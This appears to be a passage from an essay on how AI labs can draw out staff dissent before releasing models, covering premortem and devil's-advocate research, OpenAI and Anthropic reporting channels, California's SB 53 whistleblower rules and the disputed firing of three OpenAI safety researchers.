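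Executives could learn a lot from such a poll now. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

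People who talk to a reporter aren't a random sample, and "many" could mean 5% of the staff or 60%. An anonymous poll would show the actual share within a day. Executives can also ask around. Carrier Management quotes Ronald Thompson, one of the researchers behind the studies of project status reports, as advising them to seek the views of people close to the project at several levels of the organisation.

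### Imagining that the release has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, an exercise that makes it easier to voice doubts. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

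Many descriptions of the method cite a 30% figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, the study found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* misreports the study as finding that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The claim that the reasons were correct was introduced in a summary of the study.

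Better evidence came later from *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also rebounded most in the premortem group. That rebound should worry a lab, because a solution someone has just thought of is an untested safeguard. The lab could record probabilities before the team starts on solutions, and again after testing them.

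Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and the students' plan had no outcome to check their confidence against. Klein was also testing his own method.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that the people running the real project had missed. Of these experiments, this is the most relevant to an AI lab, but it doesn't show that premortems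 lead to better decisions about when to stop.

A premortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants who predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set themselves goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. A release team might similarly blame "an unusually skilled attacker" when it would be more useful to write that the team tested only two attack types.

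A premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, may not require a meeting. In small experiments on a cybersecurity plan, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that imagining failure reduced confidence more than imagining success did. It found no significant difference between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, though with only 43 students, that comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Still, evaluators who would hesitate to speak in front of a launch manager could reasonably do a premortem in writing.

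Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that news of one may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. People probably speak more freely that way. But if the executive isn't in the room, unwritten doubts can reach them only by word of mouth, which is how Linda Ham heard about the limits of the Columbia damage analysis.

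### Assigned and genuine dissenters

Some organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured decision. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues at Berkeley tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. Nemeth describes two of their experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four considered the compensation to award in a personal injury case. Partitions separated them and they communicated by computer, which let the researchers script the other members' arguments. Every participant favoured a low award. In some groups, one other member argued for a high award out of conviction. In others, that member used identical arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the genuine dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the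 case, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view.

In the second experiment, participants worked on a management problem and faced either a dissenter whom nobody had assigned or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. One had an unknown opinion, one was known to disagree with the assigned argument and one was known to believe it. Participants came up with more and better solutions only when they faced the unassigned dissenter. Even the devil's advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect. Nemeth suggests that people treat a devil's advocate as an actor because they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a role.

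These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, but did not test whether the groups made better decisions. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports more favorable results for devil's advocacy. Three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. The tendency to persist with a losing course fell in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had also disagreed from the start. So a devil's advocate may help a group make use of real disagreement it already has.

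If a lab knows that two evaluators think a model isn't ready, it should have them make their case to the executive themselves. Assigning a well-liked colleague to play the sceptic could make things worse, because the executive may become more confident and also believe that someone has properly challenged the decision.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer their staff

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can also raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation", and OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of noncompliance.

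The first right could catch optimism drift directly. An evaluator who tested only two attack types could object if she read "testing found no failures" in the summary. But she has to ask for the summary, the framework doesn't guarantee that she will get it before the release, and the summary may leave out the sentence she would object to. A lab could fix most of this by automatically sending every evaluator the final text about their own tests and giving them a day to reply.

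The word "implementation" matters in the second right because a channel that accepted only reports of violations would miss most drift. Someone who drops a caveat has probably not broken any rule in the framework.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy (version 2.2), staff could report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. That exception is sensible because the officer shares the release decision with the chief executive. Like most such channels, though, this one was mainly for reporting broken rules.

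### California's whistleblower rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. According to the text on FindLaw, employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's frontier AI law. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

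The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share summaries of the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

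This creates a route to the board that doesn't depend on the release team, but it is slow. A report that arrives just after one quarterly summary could wait three months for the next, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. A lab could instead send directors any report about a pending release the same day.

The law also protects fewer people than its sponsors first proposed. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but amendments removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A contractor hired to attack a model may know more about its weaknesses than any employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the rules apply only to people whose employment contracts come under Californian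 law, but that older state protections cover any employee who reports a violation of the law.

Another amendment matters more for optimism drift. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the amendment exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A manager acts in good faith if they sincerely believe a softened summary. An evaluator who complains only that the summary is too optimistic might therefore have no violation to report, and might struggle to show a specific and substantial danger.

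### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Formal rights do little if people are afraid to use them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It later called this a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

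The three deny it. They told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Wang admits opening an executive's email, but says this was an accident caused by an IT error and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's and Balesni's accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which is not a neutral source because it is an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers.

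Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who says California generally protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and reserves judgment on whether the firings were right.

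The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. In an open letter to the board's safety committee, the SAG and another council, the three wrote that messages about their firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The three have a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible, since Korbak's job had included talking to outside evaluators. Testers who can't tell which conversations with evaluators are allowed will have fewer of them. In the invented calculation, the direct channel's benefit falls from 46 percentage points to 9 if testers dare to use it only one time in five. OpenAI could reduce this fear and still protect its secrets by publishing a list of what staff may tell each outside assessor without asking first.

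Retaliation can also be much subtler than firing someone. An executive can leave a dissenter off the next interesting project, and nobody could prove why. An outsider such as a board member could check for this by comparing how dissenters fared over the following year with how colleagues who had agreed fared.

### When dissent becomes routine

A lab that required a minority statement for every release would soon have a standard paragraph about residual uncertainty, and executives would learn to skip it. The Catholic Church had an official devil's advocate argue against proposed saints from 1587 until 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest public critics, who believed the case he made against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

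A lab can leave dissent optional but ask objectors to identify the claim they dispute in the report, give their own probability, and state what evidence would change their minds. The executive should answer each objection in writing before the release, even if only in two sentences. The objector then knows that somebody read it, and whoever reviews the decision 90 days later can see which objections turned out to be right, including any from people who habitually object.
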